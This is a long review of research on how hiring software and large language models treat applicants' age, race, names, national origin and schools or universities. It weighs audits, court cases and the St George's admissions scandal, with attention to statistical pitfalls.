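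No court examined the software in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, the two sides planned to gather evidence first on whether the tutors were employees or independent contractors, and then on the rejected applicants. They settled in August 2023, before gathering evidence on the applicants, and the judge signed the decree the next month.

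iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to applicants whom it had allegedly rejected because of age. Shared equally among 200 people, that comes to about $1,800 each. The company denied all the allegations, admitted nothing in the settlement, and argued that its tutors were contractors whom the age discrimination law did not cover. The decree forbids it to screen tutors by age or sex or to ask for a date of birth before making a job offer, though it may ask whether an applicant is over 18. Since iTutorGroup had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, many of the other obligations, such as staff training and interviews for the rejected applicants who reapply, begin only if it starts again.

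The law firm Seyfarth disagrees with the many reports that called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. Its *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the complaint describes software that simply asked for a date of birth and applied a cut-off. The case is good evidence that an employer can automate age discrimination with simple software, but not of what a trained model does with an applicant's age. Trained models seldom contain a line of code that sets an age cut-off, which is one difficulty for the age claims against Workday, a supplier of hiring software.

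### Stating an applicant's age to a language model

Among human employers, the gap for applicants over 40 was small in Kline and colleagues' experiment, but a far larger dataset from China points to a stronger effect there. *Prime Years, Hidden Bias* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 14 million applications on a job platform and compared applicants one year apart in age. The chance of being hired fell after 30, most markedly between 35 and 50, and the decline began earlier for women. In a 2025 survey by the Australian HR Institute, 18% of HR professionals said they were not at all open to hiring people aged 65 and over (cited in Pursuit's *Over 45 and looking for a job?*).

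The easiest way to test an LLM for age bias is to write the age into the prompt as a number. Tamkin and colleagues' *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) did this with Claude 2, an Anthropic model from the same year. The researchers wrote template scenarios about people awaiting yes-or-no decisions and filled in different ages, races and genders. Claude 2 favoured women and non-white people but was less likely to decide in favour of people over 60. Greater age had a negative or neutral effect in almost every kind of decision.

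*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) reported a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It gave the models requests in English and Dutch and measured the probability that each would answer yes. The models favoured 45-year-olds over 65-year-olds, and favoured 25-year-olds by a larger margin. For many requests, the models were almost certain to answer yes or almost certain to answer no, whoever was asking. The researchers therefore also analysed the requests with an average probability of a yes between 5% and 95%, where a personal detail could affect the answer, as it could for an applicant near the cut-off.

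A more recent test in *Compared to What?* (May 2026) is less conclusive. It ran two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), on 70 of the scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues. It measured the log-odds of a yes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. The larger model's log-odds were 0.06 higher for a 20-year-old than for a reference person, and 0.72 lower for a 100-year-old. A drop of 0.72 would cut a 50% chance of a yes to 33%.

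The decline between those ages wasn't steady, however, and none of the differences reached statistical significance. The experiment compared 14 profiles with the reference, so the researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036. The smallest p-value on the larger model was 0.007, for the 20-year-old. With only 70 scenarios, a test this strict could miss an effect that mattered to applicants. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of résumé evaluation, similarly argues that researchers across the field rarely confirm that their method can detect bias at all, which makes a null result hard to interpret.

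The National's *Concern grows over AI ageism in recruitment* (2026) also describes ChatGPT as unenthusiastic about applicants over 45, at least for certain jobs. In Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, a researcher at the university describes a study that found age bias in AI hiring advice. Both are short accounts for general readers and should carry less weight than the experiments.

Asking models for their opinions gives the opposite result. *BiasLab* (2026) presented ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, with statements about hiring older or younger workers, worded both ways round so that a model that agrees with everything would not appear biased. Nine leaned towards older workers, and the tenth, MiMo V2 Flash, showed no significant preference. The lean was strong in Llama 4 Maverick, at one standard deviation, but tiny in several others. Age produced the weakest overall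 effect of the topics in the study.

These are the most recent large models in any of the age research described here, but their stated opinions are weak evidence of how they score people. Developers train models to give inoffensive answers to questions about discrimination, and a model may express goodwill towards older workers but still score one lower. Marioriyad and colleagues found a similar mismatch between what models wrote and what they chose.

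On balance, the decision experiments deserve more weight because they changed the stated age and measured a decision. They suggest that models from 2023 and 2024 put people over 60 at a disadvantage. It is unclear whether this persists in newer models. Gao and colleagues' audit of fourteen models found that racial bias in résumé screening reversed direction between model generations, and the same could happen with age. However, the audit changed only the candidates' names, so it didn't test for this.

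### Résumés that ChatGPT wrote and then scored

The best-known study of age in AI résumé scoring is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, published in *Nature* in October 2025. In June 2024, the researchers had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model then used in ChatGPT, write and score nearly 40,000 résumés.

The researchers chose 54 occupations, from chief executive to dressmaker, and 32 names, half female and half male, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age group they suggest. They requested 20 résumés from the model for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total, and collected about 5,000 more without supplying a name. They asked for each résumé to include a date of birth, a graduation date, total years of relevant experience and a list of skills, all of which the model made up.

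The model made women 1.6 years younger on average than men in the same occupation, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 fewer years of experience. US census data show no clear age difference between working men and women, so the gap didn't come from the real workforce. Guilbeault and colleagues found the same pattern in nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, which suggests that the model learned it from the internet.

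In the second phase, the model received each résumé with its job title and returned a score from 1 to 100 for quality and fit. Older applicants got higher scores. The correlation between age and score was 0.27, so age accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. After adjusting for occupation and name, the score rose by 0.04 points per year of age, or one point for every 25 years. Scores rose more steeply with age for men, and older men got the highest scores. Among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men.

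This wasn't a paired test, because ChatGPT wrote a different résumé each time. An older applicant's résumé would normally contain more experience, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score. The result therefore doesn't prove that ChatGPT prefers older applicants, a preference that would contradict the decision experiments.

The effect on scores was also small. At 0.04 points a year, the 1.6-year gap between women and men amounts to less than a tenth of a point. A point or two could still reorder a shortlist if most candidates score in the mid-90s. The more practical risk is probably in résumé writing, where a chatbot filling in the blanks may list nearly a year less experience if the applicant's name is female.

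### Graduation years, career gaps and names

Few American résumés state an age, so the graduation year is usually the strongest clue. Nikhil D'Souza, who manages an HR company in Dubai, told The National that AI may screen out experienced candidates because of their graduation dates, years of experience or career patterns. That is plausible, but few published studies have tested it by having an LLM score two versions of a résumé that differ only in graduation year.

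One reason may be that it is hard to build a test that changes only age. Suppose an applicant graduated in 2012 and has worked ever since. To make her look 20 years older, an auditor changes the year to 1992, which leaves a 20-year gap in her résumé. Filling the gap with jobs gives her more experience. Moving every date back by 20 years instead means her most recent job ended 20 years ago. Each version changes both her apparent age and something else an employer might reasonably care about. The auditor could change only a stated date of birth, but then the applicant would appear to have taken her degree in middle age, which has its own associations.

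Sample size is a further obstacle. If a model's true effect were as small as the 0.6-point gap in Kline and colleagues' experiment, and 6% of decisions flipped, an auditor would need about 13,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. An LLM can process that many cheaply, but most of the experiments above used between 70 and a few hundred cases.

There is even less evidence about career gaps. They are somewhat associated with age, and also with childcare, illness and redundancy, so a scorer that penalised them could disadvantage several groups. The models in *BiasLab* leaned towards a favourable view of employment gaps, but this again was their opinion of a statement, not a score given to a résumé. A proper test would score the same résumé with and without a two-year break, starting the career earlier in the version with the break to keep total experience constant.

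An applicant's first name can suggest their age even if every date is removed, because names go in and out of fashion. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (October 2026) tested which first names small open models chose to put in a sentence. All the models favoured names associated with older people, as well as female, popular and stereotypically white names. The sentences were artificial and involved no scoring, so this doesn't show that an older-sounding name helps an applicant. But it does complicate tests for racial and gender bias, because swapping names may also change the applicant's apparent age unless both names come from the same generation.

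## Names, race and national origin in applications

By 1982, a computer program decided which applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London would get an interview, and it scored them partly on their names and birthplaces. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, had written it to save time and make selection more consistent. He analysed how the admissions panel chose candidates and adjusted the program until, in 1979, its gradings correlated 90–95% with the panel's. In *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) emphasise this figure because it means the program copied the panel's bias and didn't add its own.

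The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school deduced it from each applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, applicants lost 15 points for having a non-European name, and women lost 3 points on average.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, discovered this through what was in effect a single paired test. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls passing an open office door in November 1986 and finding an administrator, William Evans, entering applications. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the first version would have got an interview and the second a rejection. The test changed race and sex together,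 so it couldn't separate their effects, but the 18-point difference matches the sum of the 15 and 3 points in IEEE Spectrum's account.

Accounts of the discovery differ. According to IEEE Spectrum, staff who were worried about the lack of diversity had already reviewed the program and noticed the weights, and the lecturers heard about that review. Collier writes that a senior committee examined the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. He also writes that when Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race discrimination law.

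The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The program may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. The school interviewed only about a quarter of applicants, so this was up to roughly one denied interview for every eight held. The school later offered places to three people it had rejected.

About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so comparing the school's intake with those of its neighbours would not have exposed the problem. The problem also extended beyond software. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to UK medical schools in 1990. The schools were 1.46 times less likely to accept applicants from ethnic minorities, after allowing for qualifications and some other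 factors. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name itself.

### White-associated names in 85.1% of tests

A much-quoted figure about race in modern screening software comes from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 experiment with embedding models. They added a name to the top of each of 554 real résumés. The first name suggested a race and a gender, and the surname was always Williams, a name whose holders are about as likely to be Black as white. Three models then compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and the researchers selected the 10% of résumés closest to each description.

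There were 27 tests, one for each combination of model and occupation. White-associated names did significantly better in 23 of the tests (85.1%), and Black-associated names did significantly better in 8.6%. Because 8.6% of 27 isn't a whole number, it is unclear exactly what the researchers counted. Men's names did better than women's in 14 tests and worse in 3. White men's names did better than Black men's names in all 27.

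It is easy to read 85.1% as the size of the disadvantage, but it is only the share of tests in which a difference was too large to be chance. Suppose white and Black names are equally common among the applicants, and white names make up a share *s* of the *n* résumés selected. The chi-square statistic, which the researchers used to check for chance, is then

*n*(2*s* − 1)²

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant. If white names take 51% of 10,000 places, the statistic is 10,000 × 0.02² = 4.0, so white names win the test. With only 160 places, they would need about 58%. A software company whose tool gave white names 51% of the places in every one of 27 large tests would have to report that they won 100% of tests, although the effect on any one applicant would be slight.

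The result also depended on which names the researchers chose. In the main tests, the white names were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of online text, roughly the ratio of the two groups in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used white names that were only as common as the Black ones, the models favored Black names in 14 tests and white names in 6. So the models may have been responding more to how common a name was than to the race it suggested. That would still disadvantage applicants with unusual names, but it means the 85.1% figure isn't a clean measure of racial preference.

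### Fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues measured the gap directly in an audit from June 2026. They used 6,006 entry-level US job postings, sampled to match the companies in Kline, Rose and Walters's field experiment, and 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. The names came from lists economists had used to test human employers. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

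GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names. It said yes to only the white applicant in 953 pairs and to only the Black applicant in 443, for a net shift of

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 points

with a 95% confidence interval from 1.82 to 2.43. This almost equals the 2.1-point gap that Kline, Rose and Walters found among large employers, though Gao and colleagues compare it with an adjusted figure of 1.6.

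None of the other thirteen models, released from 2024 to April 2026, significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black ones. In the table, "weak" means the result is no longer significant after allowing for the number of models tested.

| Model | Names favoured | Net shift (points) | Evidence of a real shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White | 2.12 | Strong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Black | 3.01 | Strong |
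| GLM-5.1 | Black | 1.60 | Strong |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black | 1.04 | Strong |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Black | 1.04 | Strong |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black | 0.70 | Strong |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black | 0.67 | Strong |
| GPT-4o mini | Black | 0.61 | Strong |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black | 0.40 | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black | 0.37 | Weak |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Black | 0.16 | None |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Black | 0.14 | None |

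Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-oss-120b also showed no clear shift. Most of the later gaps are smaller than the human ones. Llama 3.1 8B is the exception, with a gap about as large as Bertrand and Mullainathan's but in the opposite direction. It also flipped its decision on 3,643 pairs, or 15%, compared with 2.3% for Gemma 4. Roughly 1,460 of Llama's flips favoured the white applicant, so its decisions were unstable as well as skewed.

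The researchers also tested thirteen of the models for gender bias, comparing 48,048 pairs of men and women on each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference. Models that leaned towards Black names also tended to lean towards women, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign of a common cause in training. Claude 3 Haiku fits this pattern poorly, since it had the largest gender gap but no clear racial gap.

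The design makes the models easy to compare but does not closely resemble real screening. The models answered in one word without reasoning. The prompt included the employer, job title, location and posting date but not the duties or requirements, so the models had little to judge an applicant against. All the postings were for entry-level jobs. The closed commercial models from after 2023 were all smaller, cheaper versions (Haiku, mini, Flash and Fast), and the larger versions may behave differently.

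### Whether newer models really reversed

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. They suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced the preferences in its training text, and that developers of later models overcorrected. OpenAI's models fit this explanation well. They favoured white names by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black names by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. The later pattern also holds across eight developers, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one company's training.

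The comparison is weakest on its "before" side, which rests on GPT-3.5-turbo alone. Other audits of models from that period got different results. Claude 2, also from 2023, favoured non-white people in Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, and GPT-3.5 itself slightly favoured non-white applicants in Gaebler and colleagues' Texas audit.

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five models write emails telling applicants whether they had got a job, but did not tell the models what to decide. GPT-3.5 accepted about 26.2% of applicants with white names and 25.8% of those with Black names, a difference well within chance for the 19,200 emails it wrote. The change across OpenAI's models is therefore convincing for Gao and colleagues' prompt, but there is no good basis for concluding that models from 2023 generally favoured white applicants.

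Not all later models favour Black applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises the large experiment that VoxDev described, in which models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, both from 2024, gave lower scores to Black men and overcorrected in favour of Black women. Gao and colleagues' racial gap combines men and women, so it could hide a similar difference between them.

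### Scoring one applicant or choosing between two

The results disagree partly because auditors request different kinds of decisions. A model that judges applicants one at a time can pass both members of a pair, so a slight preference matters only if an applicant is close to the cut-off. If the model has to choose between two similar applicants, the same preference can decide the outcome every time. Choosing should therefore produce larger gaps, even if the model's underlying preferences are the same.

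Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank, had 20 models choose between two people based on a document for each. LLMs wrote the documents, such as managers' evaluations and university application letters, and each pair appeared twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped. Being chosen was good for the person in twelve scenarios, including promotion and admission to an elite university, and bad in another twelve, such as being laid off. None of the scenarios involved screening résumés.

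In the favourable scenarios, the models chose women in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 decisions. This fell to 54.1% when Rozado deleted the line stating gender and left the names. In the unfavourable scenarios, they chose men 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. An applicant's position in the prompt mattered slightly more than their gender. In the favourable gender scenarios, the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time.

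Ethnicity made much less difference. The models chose white candidates slightly less often in the favourable scenarios, but the effect was tiny (0.035 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1, a perfect one). It disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity line, even though the names remained. This broadly agrees with the small gaps Gao and colleagues found in newer models. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models preferred women when comparing two résumés but were close to even-handed when assessing each one separately, as expected from the difference between the two kinds of decision.

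*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested five models both by having them score résumés one at a time and by having them rank résumés in batches. The researchers changed names or activities on real résumés to suggest a race. When GPT-4o mini scored the résumés individually, the averages for five racial groups ranged only from 4.38 to 4.43. When it ranked batches of five, with one résumé from each group, Black applicants had an average rank of 1.7 and Native American applicants 4.3, where 1 is best. (The 1.7 comes from the paper's table. Its text gives 1.3, but the five average ranks must add up to 15, which they do only with 1.7.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave Black and white applicants almost equal scores, 4.34 and 4.36, but ranked white applicants higher, with an average rank of 2.0 against 2.9 for Black applicants.

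The résumés in a batch came from different people, so some of the difference in rank may reflect the quality of the résumés. Wen and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B scored résumés edited to suggest an Asian, Black or white applicant 0.36, 0.35 and 0.30 points lower, respectively, than the unedited originals. Most of the drop therefore came from the editing, and the Asian and Black versions scored only about 0.05 points below the white ones. They report a strong bias against Asian and Black résumés because they compare these scores with the originals.

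### How wording changes the direction

Changing the prompt can reverse which group a model favors. In An and colleagues' tests, Llama 2 13B accepted 34.8% of Black women and 30.6% of white men when the prompt didn't say how qualified the applicant was. When the prompt called the applicant "somewhat qualified", the model accepted 33.1% of Black women and 37.1% of white men. Each figure comes from about 31,500 emails, so chance can't explain the reversal. An auditor who used only one of these prompts would have reported a four-point bias and been wrong about which group the model favored under the other.

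An employer's job advertisement can have a similar influence. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese recruitment company Recruit, wrote two versions of each of 20 postings, keeping the job titles the same. The inclusive version mentioned equal opportunity and encouraged applicants from underrepresented groups. The exclusionary version used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and stressed polish and tradition. Six small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles were identical except for their stated race.

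| Stated race | Inclusive posting | Exclusionary posting | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the larger drops as a penalty for non-white candidates. This fairly describes the change, but white candidates had the lowest average under both versions. The exclusionary wording mostly removed an advantage that the other groups had under the inclusive wording. Mistral 7B, however, rated non-white candidates 1.27 points below white ones under the exclusionary wording, so an employer who used that model with that advertisement would have had a problem that does not show up in the average.

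Gender followed a similar pattern. With postings full of words like "competitive" and "decisive", women scored 6.72 and men 6.85. With words like "collaborative" and "supportive", women scored 7.53 and men 7.11. The job titles also differed between these two sets, but most of the change in women's scores remained when the models received only the descriptions.

These effects are probably larger than an employer would see in practice. The profiles contained little information and explicitly labelled race, whereas in Rozado's experiment a small ethnic difference disappeared when only the names were left. The models were also much smaller than those behind many commercial products. Even so, a screening tool that passes an audit with neutral advertisements could behave differently when customers upload their own, so audits should include a sample of real advertisements.

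### Nationality, immigration status and dialect

Much less is known about cues to an applicant's national origin than about Black and white American names, for which there are tens of thousands of pairs per model. None of the model audits above changed an applicant's nationality, country of education, immigration status or dialect, so the evidence on national origin is mostly indirect.

Hispanic names are the closest substitute for national origin. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate in three of the five models An and colleagues tested, and the gap between the most and least accepted groups ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. However, the models are old, the task was artificial, and Hispanic women had the highest acceptance rate of any group in GPT-3.5. A Hispanic name is also a poor guide to nationality, since many Americans with such names were born in the United States.

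Tests of race may also pick up some reaction to foreign origin or religion. Wilson and Caliskan's list of Black men's names includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad alongside Jermaine and Tyrone. A model that marked down the first three might be responding to a presumed religion or country, and an average over the whole list can't show this. If embedding models favour names that are common in English text, as their finding about familiar names suggests, the models may also put many foreign applicants at a disadvantage whatever their race, though Wilson and Caliskan didn't test this.

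St George's is the clearest case here of software using an applicant's birthplace, but the school combined birthplace with surname, so the separate effect of each is unknown. Lowry and Macpherson reject the possible defence that foreign origin indicated weak English, because everyone who applied through the national form would have had a good command of the language.

They also cite a study of human hiring that comes closer to isolating the effect of country of education. It followed doctors who had passed the same specialist examination in psychiatry in 1981 or 1982. By 1984, four times as many overseas graduates as British ones were still in registrar posts, a training grade. The doctors had shown competence in both English and psychiatry, so a lack of either could not easily explain the difference.

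A paired test of nationality would need to hold the right to work constant. Application forms often ask about both, and an employer may have a legitimate reason to reject someone who can't legally take the job. If an auditor changes "British" to "Nigerian" on an application for a job in London and doesn't state that both applicants have permission to work, the model may reasonably infer that the Nigerian applicant needs a visa. To test immigration status, the auditor would keep the nationality the same and change only whether the applicant is a permanent resident or needs sponsorship.

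The effect of country of education is harder to isolate. If an auditor changes a nursing degree from Manchester to Manila, the applicant's likely origin changes, but so does the institution and perhaps whether the applicant needs a further licence to practise. The auditor could state in both versions that the applicant is already licensed, which would leave the university's reputation as the main rival explanation.

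Dialect seldom shows in a résumé, which is usually a list of formal phrases, but it may be obvious in a cover letter or the transcript of a recorded interview. The Texas audit included interview transcripts, but each applicant's way of speaking was nearly the same in all eight versions, so any effect of dialect on the score would have cancelled out. To test for that effect, researchers would have to rewrite the answers in another dialect with the same content and have people who know both dialects check that neither version is a better answer.

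## Schools, universities and employers

An applicant's school, university or past employer is harder to judge than any of the cues discussed so far, because it may be evidence of how well they can do the job. Selective universities admit students with better exam results, some courses teach more than others, and an employer who has hired twenty graduates of one college has some idea of how its graduates perform.

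The college named on a résumé also reveals a good deal about the applicant's background. Children of rich parents are more likely to attend private schools and selective universities. A degree from Howard University, or from Morehouse College, where the lead plaintiff against Workday studied, suggests that the applicant is Black. A degree from Wellesley College suggests that the applicant is a woman, and one from a small regional university suggests roughly where the applicant grew up. People who agree that a college name changed a score can therefore still disagree about whether it should have.

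### The dispute over institution as a signal

The case for using the institution is that no test or résumé measures ability perfectly. Kelley's formula, a standard result in educational testing, gives the best estimate of a person's true level from an imperfect score and the average of their group:

estimate = *r* × score + (1 − *r*) × group average

Here *r* is the reliability of the score, from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no error). Suppose two applicants both score 70 on a test with a reliability of 0.8, and the averages at their schools are 60 and 50. The estimates are

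0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68

0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66

If the school averages are right, estimates that use them will on the whole be closer to the truth than the raw scores. An employer who refuses to look at an applicant's school therefore gives up some accuracy.

The argument against this is that the second applicant scores two points lower because of other people's results, even though she gave the same answers. Nothing she wrote could have changed her schoolmates' average. That average may also depend as much on parents' money as on teaching, in which case the employer is carrying an existing advantage into hiring.

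The accuracy argument weakens as the evidence about the individual improves, because *r* gets closer to 1. It also requires correct averages, but an LLM has learned about universities from what people write, not from measurements, and people write far more about Harvard than about Bridgewater State.

Even people who support considering an applicant's institution disagree about whether a weak one should count for or against the applicant. Kelley's formula lowers the estimate for someone from a weak school, but an admissions office may give that applicant extra credit, on the grounds that a good grade is harder to get there. The formula estimates what a person can do now, whereas the admissions office may care more about what they could do with better teaching.

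### College names on résumés

The Amazon résumé ranker mentioned earlier reportedly downgraded graduates of two unnamed all-women's colleges, as well as résumés containing the word "women's". Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters revealed the tool, relying on five people who knew the project. An Amazon team began building it in 2014 to give applicants one to five stars, and trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. Amazon edited the software to treat those terms neutrally but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but Dastin's sources said recruiters did look at its recommendations, though they never relied on them alone.

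In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) tested how twelve LLMs rate résumés when the applicant's name and college change. They took 400 real pairs of a résumé and a job description, ten from each of 40 occupations. Half the pairs were good matches. The researchers then varied the applicant's name and replaced the college with an Ivy League, historically Black, women's or lesser-known one. Each model rated how well each version matched the job from 1 to 10, giving 384,000 ratings in all.

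For each occupation, the researchers fitted a regression that drops any variable that contributes little to the prediction. They counted an occupation as having an educational bias if a college variable remained. By this measure, education mattered more often than race or gender in most of the models. The share of occupations with an educational bias was close to zero for GPT-4o but rose from 20% to 40% for Llama 3.1 70B.

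Like Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1%, the 40% is a share of tests, not the size of an effect. The effects are tiny. Averaged over groups of occupations, Llama 3.1's ratings for graduates of women's and historically Black colleges were all within 0.035 points of its ratings for Ivy League graduates, on a ten-point scale. Like Amazon's tool, GPT-3.5-turbo marked women's colleges down. It did so in every group of occupations, but by less than 0.02 points. Larger effects in single occupations could cancel out in these averages. The first Llama model had much larger gaps, up to 0.46 points in favour of historically Black colleges, but its ratings barely distinguished good matches from bad ones.

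The prompt also told the models to consider "educational background", the first item in its list of factors, so a model that ignored the college completely would arguably have disobeyed it. Iso and colleagues call the remaining educational bias significant, but their figures for the newer models show a slight sensitivity to a factor the prompt had listed.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on pairs of short scenarios from ten fields. Some pairs differed in a name and others in a mark of authority, such as "MIT" instead of "State University" or an analyst at a famous bank instead of a blogger. Changing the mark of authority flipped 5.8% of decisions, compared with 2.2% for names. Changing only punctuation or swapping in a synonym flipped about 5%, so the overall figure for authority is barely above noise.

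In hiring scenarios, authority flipped 10.9% of decisions. Each model judged only about ten such pairs, so this is roughly 12 flips out of 110, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 18%. Basu and Chakraborty didn't report the direction of the flips, so the figure doesn't show how often models favored the famous university. University admission decisions hardly flipped.

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that, across 18 models, having a degree raised applicants' ratings for jobs, credit and rented housing. The "educated" and "uneducated" author labels described earlier also shifted results far more than any college name did here. But a degree is a qualification that many jobs require, so neither result is much evidence of how models treat graduates of different universities.

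There is less research on past employers. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) at the freelance marketplace Malt had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate 172,800 pairings of an invented freelancer with an invented project. Changing the size or industry of the freelancer's past employer moved the ten-point rating by only 0.04 to 0.05 points, while the wrong technical skills lowered it by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The profiles described employers only by type, and a famous name like Google might well have a bigger effect.

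### Prestige or country

Famous universities are usually in rich countries, so a model that prefers MIT to the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador may be responding to the university's prestige or to its country. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these effects by adding a prestigious university in a poorer country and an obscure one in a rich country. Four small or inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, scored candidates who were identical except for their university on a scale of 0 to 10. The 30 scenarios ranged from research jobs to business loans. The table gives the average scores.

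| | United States | Latin America |
|---|---|---|
| **High prestige** | MIT: 7.758 | National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM): 7.525 |
| **Low prestige** | Framingham State: 7.467 | Guayaquil: 7.447 |

The prestige effect is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row, or 0.185 points. The country effect is the average of the left column minus the average of the right column, or 0.126 points. Both are statistically significant, and Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache conclude that prestige matters about 1.5 times as much as country.

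The data don't show that a university's prestige matters more than its country. Subtracting the country effect from the prestige effect cancels out MIT and Guayaquil, leaving only UNAM minus Framingham State. That difference is 0.058 points, with a confidence interval from −0.072 to 0.186, so country could easily matter as much as prestige. In the hiring scenarios, the country effect was slightly larger (0.187, against 0.160 for prestige).

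Three of the universities in the table are within 0.08 points of one another, and MIT is well above them all. Much of what looks like two general effects may therefore be a general tendency of the model to score MIT higher. The table can't distinguish between these explanations because each cell contains only one university.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on the dispute over signals. It gave candidates from MIT and Guayaquil a publication either in *Nature* or in an obscure journal (which Leyva-Vázquez edits, as the paper discloses). MIT candidates scored 0.53 points higher than Guayaquil candidates when the publication was in the obscure journal, but only 0.15 points higher when it was in *Nature*. Kelley's formula would predict this smaller gap, since the institution should count for less when there is strong evidence about the person. It could also be a ceiling effect,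 because candidates with a *Nature* paper scored close to 8 and may have had little room to rise.

Models don't always favour people from rich countries. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured requesters from the Global South, especially from low-income countries, while two small open models favoured the Global North. But the models were deciding whom to help, and a model might sensibly treat poverty as a reason to share a paper and not as a reason to hire someone.

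### Peer review as an analogy to marking

The most detailed experiments on prestige and written work concern peer review, in which researchers judge papers submitted for publication by other researchers. Peer review resembles essay marking in that both involve scoring a text against criteria, but a research paper, unlike a school essay, rests on laboratory work or data that the reader can't see.

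Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, took ten papers from the journal *PNAS* and replaced the real authors with invented ones. They used 40 names and four universities: the prestigious Harvard and Stanford, and a little-known university in the same state as each. GPT-4o mini, acting first as editor and then as reviewer, answered each of five prompts 50 times for every combination of paper, name and university. Including anonymous controls, this produced 402,500 responses between December 2024 and February 2025.

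Papers from the little-known universities got quality scores about 1.0% lower from the "editor" and 0.6% lower from the "reviewer". The reviewer recommended rejecting 7.2% of them, against a baseline of 6.7%, a difference that is only just significant (p = 0.045). Women's rejection rate relative to men's was 1.6 percentage points higher at the little-known universities than at the prestigious ones, and this result held after correction for the number of tests. All ten papers had been good enough for *PNAS*, so few were near the point of rejection, and prestige might change more decisions among weaker papers.

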